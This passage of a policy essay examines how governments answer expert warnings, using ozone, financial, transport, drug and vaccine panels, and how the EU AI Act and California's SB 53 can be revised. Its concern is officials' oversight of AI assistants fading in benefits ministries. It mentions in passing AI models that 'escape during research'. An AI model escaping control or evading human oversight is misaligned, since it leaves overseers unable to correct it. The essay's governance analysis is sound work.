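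People outside the expert community sometimes notice a new danger first. French beekeepers reported in 1994 that many of their bees were not returning to the hive, and scientists then gathered evidence against an insecticide used on seeds. In a ministry, the first to notice might be a clerk who hasn't rejected any of an AI system's proposals in months, or a charity that helps people appeal decisions. The EU panel can hear from such people at a hearing, but only if some members already suspect a problem.

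Scientists' standards of proof also make a panel more likely to miss a real danger. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the Environment Agency's study, criticises researchers who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Such caution is useful in a journal, where a false result can mislead other researchers for years, but a panel that used the same standard would give its warning late. The first scientifically credible warning about carbon dioxide and the climate came in 1897. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote of a "discernible human influence", and in 2007 it expressed "very high confidence" that people were warming the planet. The Environment Agency left climate change out of its first volume of lessons from early warnings, published in 2001, because the subject still seemed too controversial.

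With gradual disempowerment, experts may also disagree about whether the change is bad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, 58.3 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9 per cent of the public. The experts may be right, since they know more about what AI can do. But they may be thinking of their own work, where they can check an AI assistant's answers, rather than the work of an official with six hundred claims to approve. Nobody will be able to check these forecasts until the 2040s.

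The jury theorem can help with such a disagreement only if the question has a correct answer. Whether officials catch planted errors is a factual question, but whether their failure to do so matters when the assistant is usually right depends partly on how much one values human control for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the trouble with political decisions is often an ambiguous question. A vote on whether the ministries are in danger would be ambiguous in this way because it would combine both questions.

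Suppose each of the sixty members has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the evidence that officials have stopped checking, and a 70 per cent chance of regarding this as a serious harm. If these judgements are independent, an average of only 49 per cent of members will hold both views, and an alert that depends on both will pass about 39 per cent of the time. An opinion limited to the facts would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. The panel could vote on the facts separately and let elected politicians debate the value of human control.

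## How governments have answered expert warnings in other fields

Even when an expert panel is right, its warning has little effect unless an authority responds. The AI panels are too new to show how governments will treat their warnings, but expert bodies on ozone, finance, transport, drugs and vaccines have much longer records. Some governments must review their rules on a fixed schedule, some must reply to expert advice by a deadline, and others can ignore the advice or even remove the experts from their posts.

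### Scheduled reviews: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that harm the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Its modest original limits required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from the 1986 level by the late 1990s (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2018).

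The negotiators expected the science to change, so they built reviews into the treaty. Since 1990, the parties (the countries that have joined) have had to assess at least every four years whether the limits are still right, even if nobody has raised an alarm. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.

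If the parties to the Montreal Protocol want a tighter limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, they can adopt an "adjustment". The treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting where the parties decide on it. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, under the rule in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

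The parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFCs. In London in June 1990, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, according to the text in a Marine Mammal Commission collection of treaties. In October 1991, the scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer as well as in winter. This was worrying because many people live there and spend more time outdoors in the warmer months. In Copenhagen in November 1992, 13 months after the panel's report, the parties moved the deadline for developed countries forward to the start of 1996. The adjustments bound all parties, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms, and took effect ten months later, in September 1993.

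Under the treaty, countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The fast procedure in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* can tighten the rules only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. If an AI treaty with a similar procedure capped the share of benefit claims that officials could approve without a real review, its members could lower the cap quickly. But they would first have to agree on what counts as a real review, and there is no measure of human influence as simple as a tonne of CFCs.

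It also helped the ozone negotiators that relatively few companies made CFCs and that those companies were developing substitutes. By contrast, a ministry that has let its experienced officials go has no ready substitute for its AI assistant.

### Act or explain: the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) deals with dangers that build up more like gradual disempowerment. The EU set it up in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. One such threat is a country's households borrowing more and more against overpriced homes. Nothing fails while the debt accumulates, and each loan may look sensible to both the bank and the buyer.

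The ESRB can send a warning, which describes a danger, or a recommendation, which asks for particular measures. Neither is legally binding, but a recommendation, unlike a warning, requires its recipient to "act or explain". The recipient must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, or give an adequate justification for doing nothing.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned Luxembourg and seven other countries about their housing markets in 2016. In 2019 it sent recommendations to Luxembourg and five of the others: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. Delano, a local news magazine, reported that Luxembourg's government had by then proposed a law that would allow limits on mortgages, but parliament had not adopted it. Parliament passed the law in December 2019, less than three months after the ESRB published its recommendation.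 Since January 2021, lenders in Luxembourg have had to limit most mortgages to between 80 and 100 per cent of the home's value, depending on the buyer.

This sequence suggests that a duty to respond helps, because three years of a warning without one had not produced the law. However, the bill was already before parliament, so the recommendation may only have sped up its passage. A government under the same duty can also refuse, as the Netherlands did when the ESRB asked it to lower its limit of 100 per cent. It kept the limit partly to avoid shutting out first-time buyers.

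Dierick, in a Belgian finance journal, writes that ESRB recommendations have "a very high compliance rate". The ESRB's assessors can accept a good explanation for inaction, so a high rate suggests that governments take the procedure seriously but doesn't measure how many rules they changed. Dierick attributes the rate partly to the possibility of publication and to the ESRB's composition. Its voting members are mostly central bank governors, so they include people who can carry out some of its advice or press their own governments to do so. The EU's AI panel consists largely of academics, who hold no comparable office at home.

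The ESRB keeps checking what happened to its advice. It reported on the six countries in February 2022 and again in its *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023). Germany, which had received only a warning in 2019, got a recommendation in early 2022, and the ESRB published a first assessment of Germany's response in July 2024. An AI panel could likewise keep checking whether a ministry had followed its advice. But the second report came more than four years after the 2019 recommendations, about as long as the time between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2026, so an AI panel would need to check much sooner.

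### A reply within 90 days: the US National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't make anyone follow its recommendations, but the secretary of transportation must reply formally within 90 days to any the secretary receives. Under the law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the secretary can adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it. The secretary must give a timetable when accepting and reasons when refusing.

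Most NTSB recommendations succeed, at least by the NTSB's own count. It has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it closed 67 with an acceptable response and 9 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of 88 per cent. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, puts the rate since the NTSB's creation at almost 82 per cent. The 2025 rate is flattering because it excludes recommendations that are still open, which can stay open for years.

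These rates also include advice to manufacturers, trade unions and others whom the 90-day law does not cover. According to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB only asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The law does cover advice to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the transport department. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA because the agency's response was unacceptable or the recommendation had been superseded. Better versions probably replaced some of the superseded ones, so the share the FAA refused is probably smaller. Still, these figures don't suggest that the FAA accepts more advice than organisations with no legal duty to reply, though the advice it receives may also be more expensive to follow.

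An authority can answer expert warnings for years without acting on them, as the dispute over ADS-B In shows. Many aircraft already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can alert pilots to other aircraft nearby. Since February 2008, the NTSB has pressed the FAA to require ADS-B In, according to The Air Current, and the FAA has repeatedly refused in official letters. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, counts 17 such recommendations since 2006, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

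In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to Homendy (2026), ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision instead of 19.5, and the helicopter's crew, who got no alert, 48 seconds before. Homendy also said that the NTSB first asked for a collision-avoidance system after a crash in 1969, and that the FAA introduced one two decades later, after Congress ordered it to.

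The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA after the Washington collision. In September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's replies unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had taken other steps, such as ordering helicopters and planes to stay apart. Its head, Bryan Bedford, had said the agency could require ADS-B In on its own but would prefer direction from Congress. The Air Current reports that the FAA has now promised to start writing rules, though their timing could depend on Congress.

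Congress also had trouble agreeing. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives. The House then voted 396 to 10 for a rival bill that the NTSB said did not carry out its recommendation. On 7 December 2026, negotiators from both chambers reached a final agreement that would require ADS-B In, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that the requirement would apply from 2031. If Congress passes the bill, the requirement would take effect 23 years after the NTSB requested it in 2008.

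The families of those killed in the collision have lobbied Congress for the bill, and they could point to years of public refusals. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a similar event to push legislators to act. In the benefits ministries, where officials approve nearly everything their AI assistants propose, a public record of refused advice could be just as embarrassing, but people might never have a reason to look it up.

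The NTSB also has an easier job than an AI panel in some ways. Its investigators start with wreckage, recordings and a known accident time. They usually send their advice to an agency that can write the missing rule, whereas the EU's panel sends alerts to an office that mainly enforces existing rules.

### Advisers overruled or removed

Some governments have dealt with unwelcome advice by removing the people who gave it. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs assesses how harmful drugs are. Ministers must consult it before changing a drug's legal class, which determines the penalties, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest, but the government moved it up to class B. In early 2009 ministers also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from class A.

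David Nutt, a specialist in the effects of drugs on the brain, chaired the council. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD, and he criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him on 30 October, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

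Johnson had a point, since ministers need to be able to disagree with their advisers in private. But Nutt had spoken about his own field, and his dismissal gave other advisers a reason to keep quiet about theirs. In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. It promised them freedom from political interference and a public explanation when it decided against their advice. This was close to a duty to respond, although it had no deadline and was not law.

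Ministers still chose which advice to accept. A ban on mephedrone, a stimulant, took effect within three weeks of the council recommending it in spring 2010, but in 2023 the government banned nitrous oxide against the council's advice. In both cases the government preferred the stricter course. A government that hopes for economic growth from AI might prefer looser rules and respond more readily to experts who say a danger is exaggerated.

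The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, on vaccines. Recommendations that the CDC adopts affect which vaccines insurers cover, and since 1993 the committee has decided which vaccines a federal programme for children pays for, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 members and appointed replacements. The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

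Medical organisations sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of the new appointees, suspended the January changes and set aside the new committee's votes (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy relied on a law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced, and called the people Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified". The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing in October, the appeals court's chief judge questioned whether Murphy had properly justified the block.

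The order kept those appointees off the committee but left it with too few members to make recommendations. By early October it had cancelled two meetings. Rochelle Walensky, a former head of the CDC, told a medical conference that decisions were still pending about an early extra dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and about updated advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines. Professional societies have published their own recommendations, but one of their leaders, Jason Goldman, called this a "Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace the committee. In June the government gave the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines. Nominations for new members are open until 31 December 2026.

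Johnson removed one critic and left a working council, while Kennedy replaced everyone on a committee whose advice had direct consequences for patients. A minister gains little from taking over a committee that everyone ignores, so giving an AI panel's warnings more legal force would also give future ministers a stronger motive to choose its members for their opinions. The American lawsuit suggests that written standards for membership can help, because the doctors could ask a court to enforce them. But enforcement may take months, and a court can't supply new experts.

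### What a useful duty would need

The cases point to several features that could make a response more likely. Someone in particular has to be responsible for answering, by a known date and with public reasons. It also helps if a suitable remedy already exists and if the advisers can't lose their posts for giving unwelcome advice. The EU's qualified alert has only some of these features:

| | Montreal Protocol | ESRB recommendation | NTSB recommendation | EU qualified alert |
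|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | All parties | The named government or authority | The secretary of transportation | The AI Office |
| By when | A review at least every four years | A date in each recommendation | 90 days | Two weeks after a complete alert |
| Reasons for refusing | None required | Required | Required | None required |
| Remedy at hand | A lower limit on a listed chemical | Mortgage limits, capital rules for banks | Often an equipment rule | Enforcement, but no procedure for revising a rule |
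| Advisers' tenure | Parties convene the panels | Mostly governors with protected terms | Five-year terms, but the president dismissed a member in 2025 | Two-year terms that the Commission can renew |

A ready remedy may be the most valuable of these. Luxembourg already had a bill, and the ozone negotiators only had to change a date. The ADS-B In recommendation also had a remedy, a responsible official, a deadline and a duty to give reasons, but the FAA resisted it for 18 years. The equipment was expensive, and until the collision its cost was easier to see than its benefit. A rule that made ministries keep enough trained officials to decide claims without AI would also be expensive, and its benefit would be hard to see until something went wrong.

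Five cases can't prove what causes governments to act, because they differ in the danger, the country and the decade as well as in the law. Governments may have accepted a strict procedure for ozone because they already wanted to protect the ozone layer, in which case their willingness explains more of the result than the procedure does. Famous successes and scandals are also easier to find than ordinary advice that an official accepted or set aside.

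A better test would compare similar warnings from one body that carry different duties to respond. The ESRB's housing work comes close. In 2019 it sent recommendations to some countries and only warnings to others, including, according to Chronicle.lu, Germany, France, the Czech Republic, Iceland and Norway. But the ESRB tends to send recommendations where it considers the danger more serious or persistent, so if those countries then did more, the reason could be the danger rather than the duty. Researchers could get cleaner evidence if an AI safety institute chose at random which of its less urgent findings would require a written reply, then compared what happened to the two groups.

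### Does a duty to respond give experts too much power?

A duty to respond gives unelected experts some control over a government's agenda. Officials who must answer a panel by Friday have less time that week for problems that matter more to voters. A panel that sent twenty warnings a year could take up much of a small office's time, and if each reply had to discuss a possible amendment, the panel would in effect choose which laws to reopen. A minister may also accept advice she believes is wrong, because she will be blamed if she publicly rejects it and the experts turn out to be right.

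This objection is particularly strong in the EU. Under the treaties, the elected European Parliament normally cannot propose laws. It can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines. If the Commission had a general duty to answer the scientific panel's requests for new laws, sixty appointed experts would have much the same right as Parliament.

Defenders of a duty to respond usually say that it requires governments to give reasons, not to follow the advice. The Dutch government and the FAA both had to answer expert warnings, yet the Dutch government kept its mortgage limit and the FAA refused to require ADS-B In. These refusals make the duty look weak as a protection against danger, but they are good evidence that it doesn't let experts govern. Elected politicians also create the duty by law and can repeal it. If they never have to give reasons, voters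 may find it hard to tell whether they considered a warning before rejecting it or simply ignored it.

The reply is convincing as long as the authority can answer briefly. It should be able to write that it agrees about the danger but has more urgent work, and let others judge that reason. The duty would be much harder to defend if the authority had to draft a law each time, or if the experts could keep rejecting its explanation until they got the answer they wanted.

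The objection is weaker for qualified alerts than for a general duty. The panel needs 31 votes to send one, so it is unlikely to send many. The AI Office already has to decide what to do within two weeks of a complete alert, so EU legislators have accepted this much influence over its agenda. Adding a few sentences of explanation would give the panel no new control over what the office works on.

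The objection is stronger if the panel wants an answer about the law itself, because the Commission could reasonably insist that deciding when to propose an amendment is its own political responsibility. A version of the American procedure might still suit both sides. The Commission would choose between accepting the panel's advice in full, accepting it in part, and refusing it with reasons. For example, the panel might report that officials in six countries no longer checked their assistants' proposals. If the Commission replied that staffing was a matter for national governments, the panel would know to write to them instead, and members of the European Parliament could dispute the answer.

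A stronger duty would also make the panel's membership more contentious. The Commission would have to defend its refusals in public, and every two years it would decide whether to reappoint the members who had forced it to do so. A longer, non-renewable term would remove the temptation to drop them, but the panel would lose experienced members who might have served again.

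## Which AI rules can be revised, by whom and how fast

A government can respond promptly to an expert warning without changing the rule. Changing it requires a legal instrument and someone with the authority to use it. In the EU, the Commission can explain the AI Act's duties on its own, but only Parliament and the Council can rewrite most of them. The quicker instruments mostly give advice or adjust details, so a panel that wants a new duty on human oversight needs Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, which is the slowest route.

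### Guidelines, the Code of Practice and standards

The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act and must cover the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amending law of July 2026, requires the Commission to involve the AI Board in writing the guidelines and to consider the needs of small companies and local public authorities. The Commission doesn't have to consult the scientific panel.

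Guidelines are "by nature, non-binding interpretative tools", according to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), and the Commission would need a new legal power to make them binding. They can also be slow. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain in guidelines which systems count as high-risk. The Commission consulted the public in June and July 2025 but was still preparing the text in May 2026.

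The Code of Practice for general-purpose models can change without a vote in any parliament. Drafting the first version took about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board must "regularly" check whether the Code achieves its aims, but the Act sets no date for a new edition. The Commission judges whether the Code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Until July 2026 it could also have extended a code to the whole EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with a committee of member states. The amending law removed that power, so a revised Code would bind only the companies that sign it.

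Technical standards carry more weight, because companies that follow one may presume that they meet the matching legal duty once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission consults the AI Board and interested groups, then asks European standards organisations to write the standards. A standard on human oversight could require benefits software to insert known errors and record how many the officials catch. But the standards for high-risk systems were so late that legislators cited the delay as a reason for postponing the legal duties.

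### What the Commission can change by itself

The fastest binding instrument is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend the parts of the AI Act where Parliament and the Council have given it that power. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one blocks the change, but they cannot amend it.

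The Commission can use delegated acts to change the computing threshold for systemic risk in Article 51 and to add high-risk uses under Article 7. A new use must belong to one of the eight listed areas, such as employment or essential services, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

The July postponement also delayed Article 7, which now applies only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. On a plain reading, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year but can't add to it by delegated act until then.

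None of these powers allows the Commission to tighten Article 14, which requires human oversight. A power that legislators added in July 2026 can only relax it. Under this power, the Commission must specify by August 2027 when makers of products such as lifts or toys may skip some of the Act's requirements, potentially including oversight, because product law already protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall.

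### The reviews in Article 112

Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets fixed dates for the Commission to review it. The yearly review covers only the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, whether more systems need transparency rules, and whether the AI Office has enough power. The first review of the whole Act, including human oversight, is due by 2 August 2029, and the next one four years later.

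The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", so it decides whether to propose any. In each review, according to the European Commission's text, it must take into account the findings of the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". The scientific panel could count as one of these bodies, but the article doesn't name it.

The first yearly review gives some idea of how the Commission handles evidence. Its newest incident data were almost a year old when the review came out in May 2026. The data came from a database that draws mostly on news coverage, and the Commission's staff excluded hypothetical risks that had not yet harmed anyone. That filter is reasonable for sorting thousands of news items, but applying it to expert evidence would discard most early warnings. The benefits ministries would probably never appear in such a database, because news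 outlets don't report habitual approval.

Several respondents asked why the high-risk list doesn't explicitly mention AI that manages access to welfare and social housing. The Commission promised to monitor this area closely and gather data on actual harms. The next assessment, due in 2026, is the first the panel could influence.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Changing anything else in the Act requires a full amendment. The Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council each amend it, and both have to accept the same final version. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which added the nudifier ban, was the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

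The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down in April 2026 over machinery and medical devices, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

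That was faster than the original Act, which took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. Legislators hurried because, without a new law, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. A warning about slow disempowerment would not come with a deadline like that.

Companies had campaigned for a delay well before the proposal. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. Six days later, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission*. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, joined the calls for delay that September, PYMNTS reported. The United States also applied pressure,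 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement*. Shortly before the final deal, the heads of Ericsson, SAP and Siemens warned negotiators against over-regulation, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The deal gave stand-alone systems a sixteen-month delay, shorter than the two years the chief executives had requested in July.

Expert warnings about the dangers of AI played little visible part in the deal. The Commission did not announce the scientific panel's members until more than three weeks after it was reached. The Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society are supposed to advise on the Act, did not yet exist in April. Thirty-five organisations and researchers complained that the Commission had instead tested its ideas in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

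According to the European Parliament's resolution, legislators received formal opinions from the European Central Bank, the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. The EU's data-protection authorities gave a joint opinion in January. It is hard to tell how much these opinions influenced the law. In its preamble, legislators justified the delay by citing late standards and unprepared national authorities, and the ban on nudifier apps by citing the apps' spread.

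One expert report that did matter was about economic growth. The EU commissioned Draghi's 2024 study of European competitiveness, and Lawfare credits him with prompting the Commission's change of course. EU leaders took up his findings in October 2024, according to the Council of the European Union, and the amended AI Act followed 21 months later. Draghi's readers had the power to act, and many already wanted simpler rules, but experts who ask for a costly new duty can't count on either advantage.

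Many of the Omnibus's changes loosened the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it; they only have to "take measures to support" their learning. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write rules for that AI under machinery law.

Legislators moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Public authorities using an AI assistant that enters service before the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then. The postponement therefore extends this grace period to assistants that the benefits ministries buy in the meantime.

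Other changes tightened the rules. They included the new ban and gave the AI Office power over AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. The Office can fine these suppliers and inspect their premises. Benefits software is not among the exceptions, so the Office may supervise the ministries' suppliers as well as the models.

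### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires the state's Department of Technology to assess new evidence every year and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions, which appear in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" trains such models, and a "large frontier developer" also has, together with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million.

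The department must consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and the thresholds used elsewhere. It should also prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know early whether the law covers it. It accepted public comments until June 2026. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and in August the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* did not yet list one.

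The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any change. The clause on yearly recommendations doesn't require it to vote or reply. Earlier plans would have given experts and officials more power. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the bill's main definition by regulation each year. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

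Unlike the EU's alert, California's clause sends advice about the law itself to people who can change it, on a date known in advance. The drawback is that the advice can be narrow. The department must say whether the law still applies to the right companies, but nobody has to assess whether those companies' duties still work.

### Alerts, thresholds, dates and incidents

Numerical thresholds are the easiest triggers to check. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and nobody has to agree that the model is dangerous. But a compute threshold misses models trained efficiently enough to stay below it. It also ignores how people use a model, so it wouldn't trigger a revision if officials in a ministry stopped checking an ordinary model's output.

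A *fixed review date* works even if nobody is worried, so it is useful for slow changes but no help with sudden ones. The review may also come too early to find anything. In 2025, most member states that took part told the Commission they had too little experience of the Act to suggest changes.

Fixed dates also help companies plan. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start six months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

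*Reported incidents* bring evidence and public attention, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, but only after harm or a near miss. They also favour dramatic events. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 is concerned with catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". If an AI assistant wrongly refused small payments for ten years, the total loss could exceed a billion dollars without any single incident coming close. California will publish yearly summaries of serious incidents from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but these will also miss losses that build up gradually.

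Expert alerts can come before any harm occurs and can describe a problem nobody has thought to count. They depend on people noticing the problem and agreeing on it, and in the EU agreement requires 31 of the scientific panel's 60 members. A qualified alert must also name a model.

Combining these triggers would probably work better than perfecting any one of them. An expert body could choose a measure of human influence, such as the share of planted errors that officials catch, and ministries could report it every six months. If the share fell below half in three countries, the Commission would have to review the rule on human approval. The experts would have to make a judgement only once, when choosing the measure, and nobody would have to win a vote each time the figures got worse. Ministries could cheat by planting easy errors, so someone independent would have to choose the errors.

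### The benefits ministries, step by step

The same problem looks different when traced through the law, starting with ministries in six EU countries in December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin.

The process could stop immediately for lack of data. A ministry's impact assessment might be the first document to record how many errors officials catch, but ministries with older AI assistants may not have to write one until August 2030. This example assumes that all six ministries volunteer their figures in early 2028, and that officials miss 19 out of every 20 planted errors.

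The panel could then prepare a qualified alert about a model whose latest update raised refusals in all six countries, and an ordinary opinion stating that human approval no longer protects claimants in those countries. The opinion would have a better chance of passing if it kept to the facts.

Suppose both texts pass in March 2028. The alert goes to the AI Office, which asks the developer for its test results. The developer promises to test future updates on old claims first, and the Office closes the case that summer. The experts and the Office have done their jobs well, but the officials still have six hundred claims a day to handle, and nobody is required to respond to the experts' public opinion.

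If the Commission decided to act on the opinion anyway, it would have these instruments:

| Instrument | What it could do about human approval | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Explain that approval without time to check is not effective oversight | Ministries may ignore them |
| Code of Practice | Get model developers to study the risk | It doesn't apply to ministries |
| Technical standard | Build tests with planted errors into the software | It can't give officials more time |
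| Delegated act | Nothing, since benefits software is already high-risk | The Commission can't use one to tighten the oversight rule |
| Yearly review | Record the problem | It covers only the two lists |
| Review of the whole Act | Lead to a proposed amendment | Due only in August 2029 |
| Amendment | Require ministries to test officials' checking and act on the results | Parliament and the Council must agree |

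Guidelines would be the sensible first step, and the Commission could perhaps publish them within a year. Most ministries would rather follow them than explain in court why they hadn't. But a ministry short of money could leave its caseloads unchanged, and a claimant would then have to persuade a judge that the binding rule already required more.

An amendment would take much longer. If the Commission proposed it with the 2029 review, and Parliament and the Council acted as quickly as they did on the Omnibus, the new rule would enter into force in April 2030, about two years after the panel's opinion. At the pace of the original Act, it would enter into force in late 2032. In the quicker case, the new oversight rule would enter into force four months before some ministries first had to comply with the old one.

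The Commission can propose an amendment at any time, without waiting for 2029, and it doesn't have to explain why it hasn't proposed one.

### The smallest change that would help

The Omnibus left Article 90, on qualified alerts, unchanged, but it gave national authorities a right that the panel lacks. An authority that has good reason to suspect that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the Act can ask the Office to look into it. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to use its powers or give its reasons for not using them. Legislators have therefore already accepted an act-or-explain duty for the AI Office, though only for enforcement.

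A similar duty could link the panel's warnings to revision. When the panel states in an alert or opinion that a rule fails to cover a danger or no longer works, the Commission would have four months to reply, either naming the instrument it meant to use or giving its reasons for using none. The next yearly report under Article 112 would list these replies, so Parliament and the Council would see them. The duty has to include opinions because the ministries' problem doesn't fit an alert.

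The Commission adopted the regulation on the scientific panel as an implementing act. It might therefore be able to add a duty to give the panel reasons whenever the AI Office closes an alert, without an amendment to the AI Act. A legal duty to consider changing the Act, and to report on this every year, would be safer in the Act itself, because the Commission could remove it from an implementing act as easily as it had added it.

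The replies themselves would take little staff time. If each took one official three weeks, ten replies a year would take about two thirds of a full-time post. That would still be noticeable in an office with too few people to investigate models, and some replies would concern dangers that turned out not to exist.

Answering the panel candidly could weaken the Commission's position in court. Suppose the panel reported that the Act might not cover models that escape during research, and the Commission agreed and said it would propose an amendment. A developer facing a fine for such an escape would show that reply to the court. The Commission's lawyers would therefore want every answer to be vague, particularly while a case was open. Letting the Commission give the panel its reasons in confidence until the case ended would reduce this problem, but legislators would learn of the gap later.

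A panel that asks for a revision of the Act also takes a risk, because Parliament and the Council can change any proposal and the panel can't know whether the result will be stricter or weaker. The companies that obtained a delay in 2026 would lobby again. The Commission might propose that ministries keep enough trained officials to check their assistants' work, and end up with a law that postpones human oversight for another two years. Amendments could also make the rules stricter, as happened when the nudifier ban became law in a package meant to simplify the Act.
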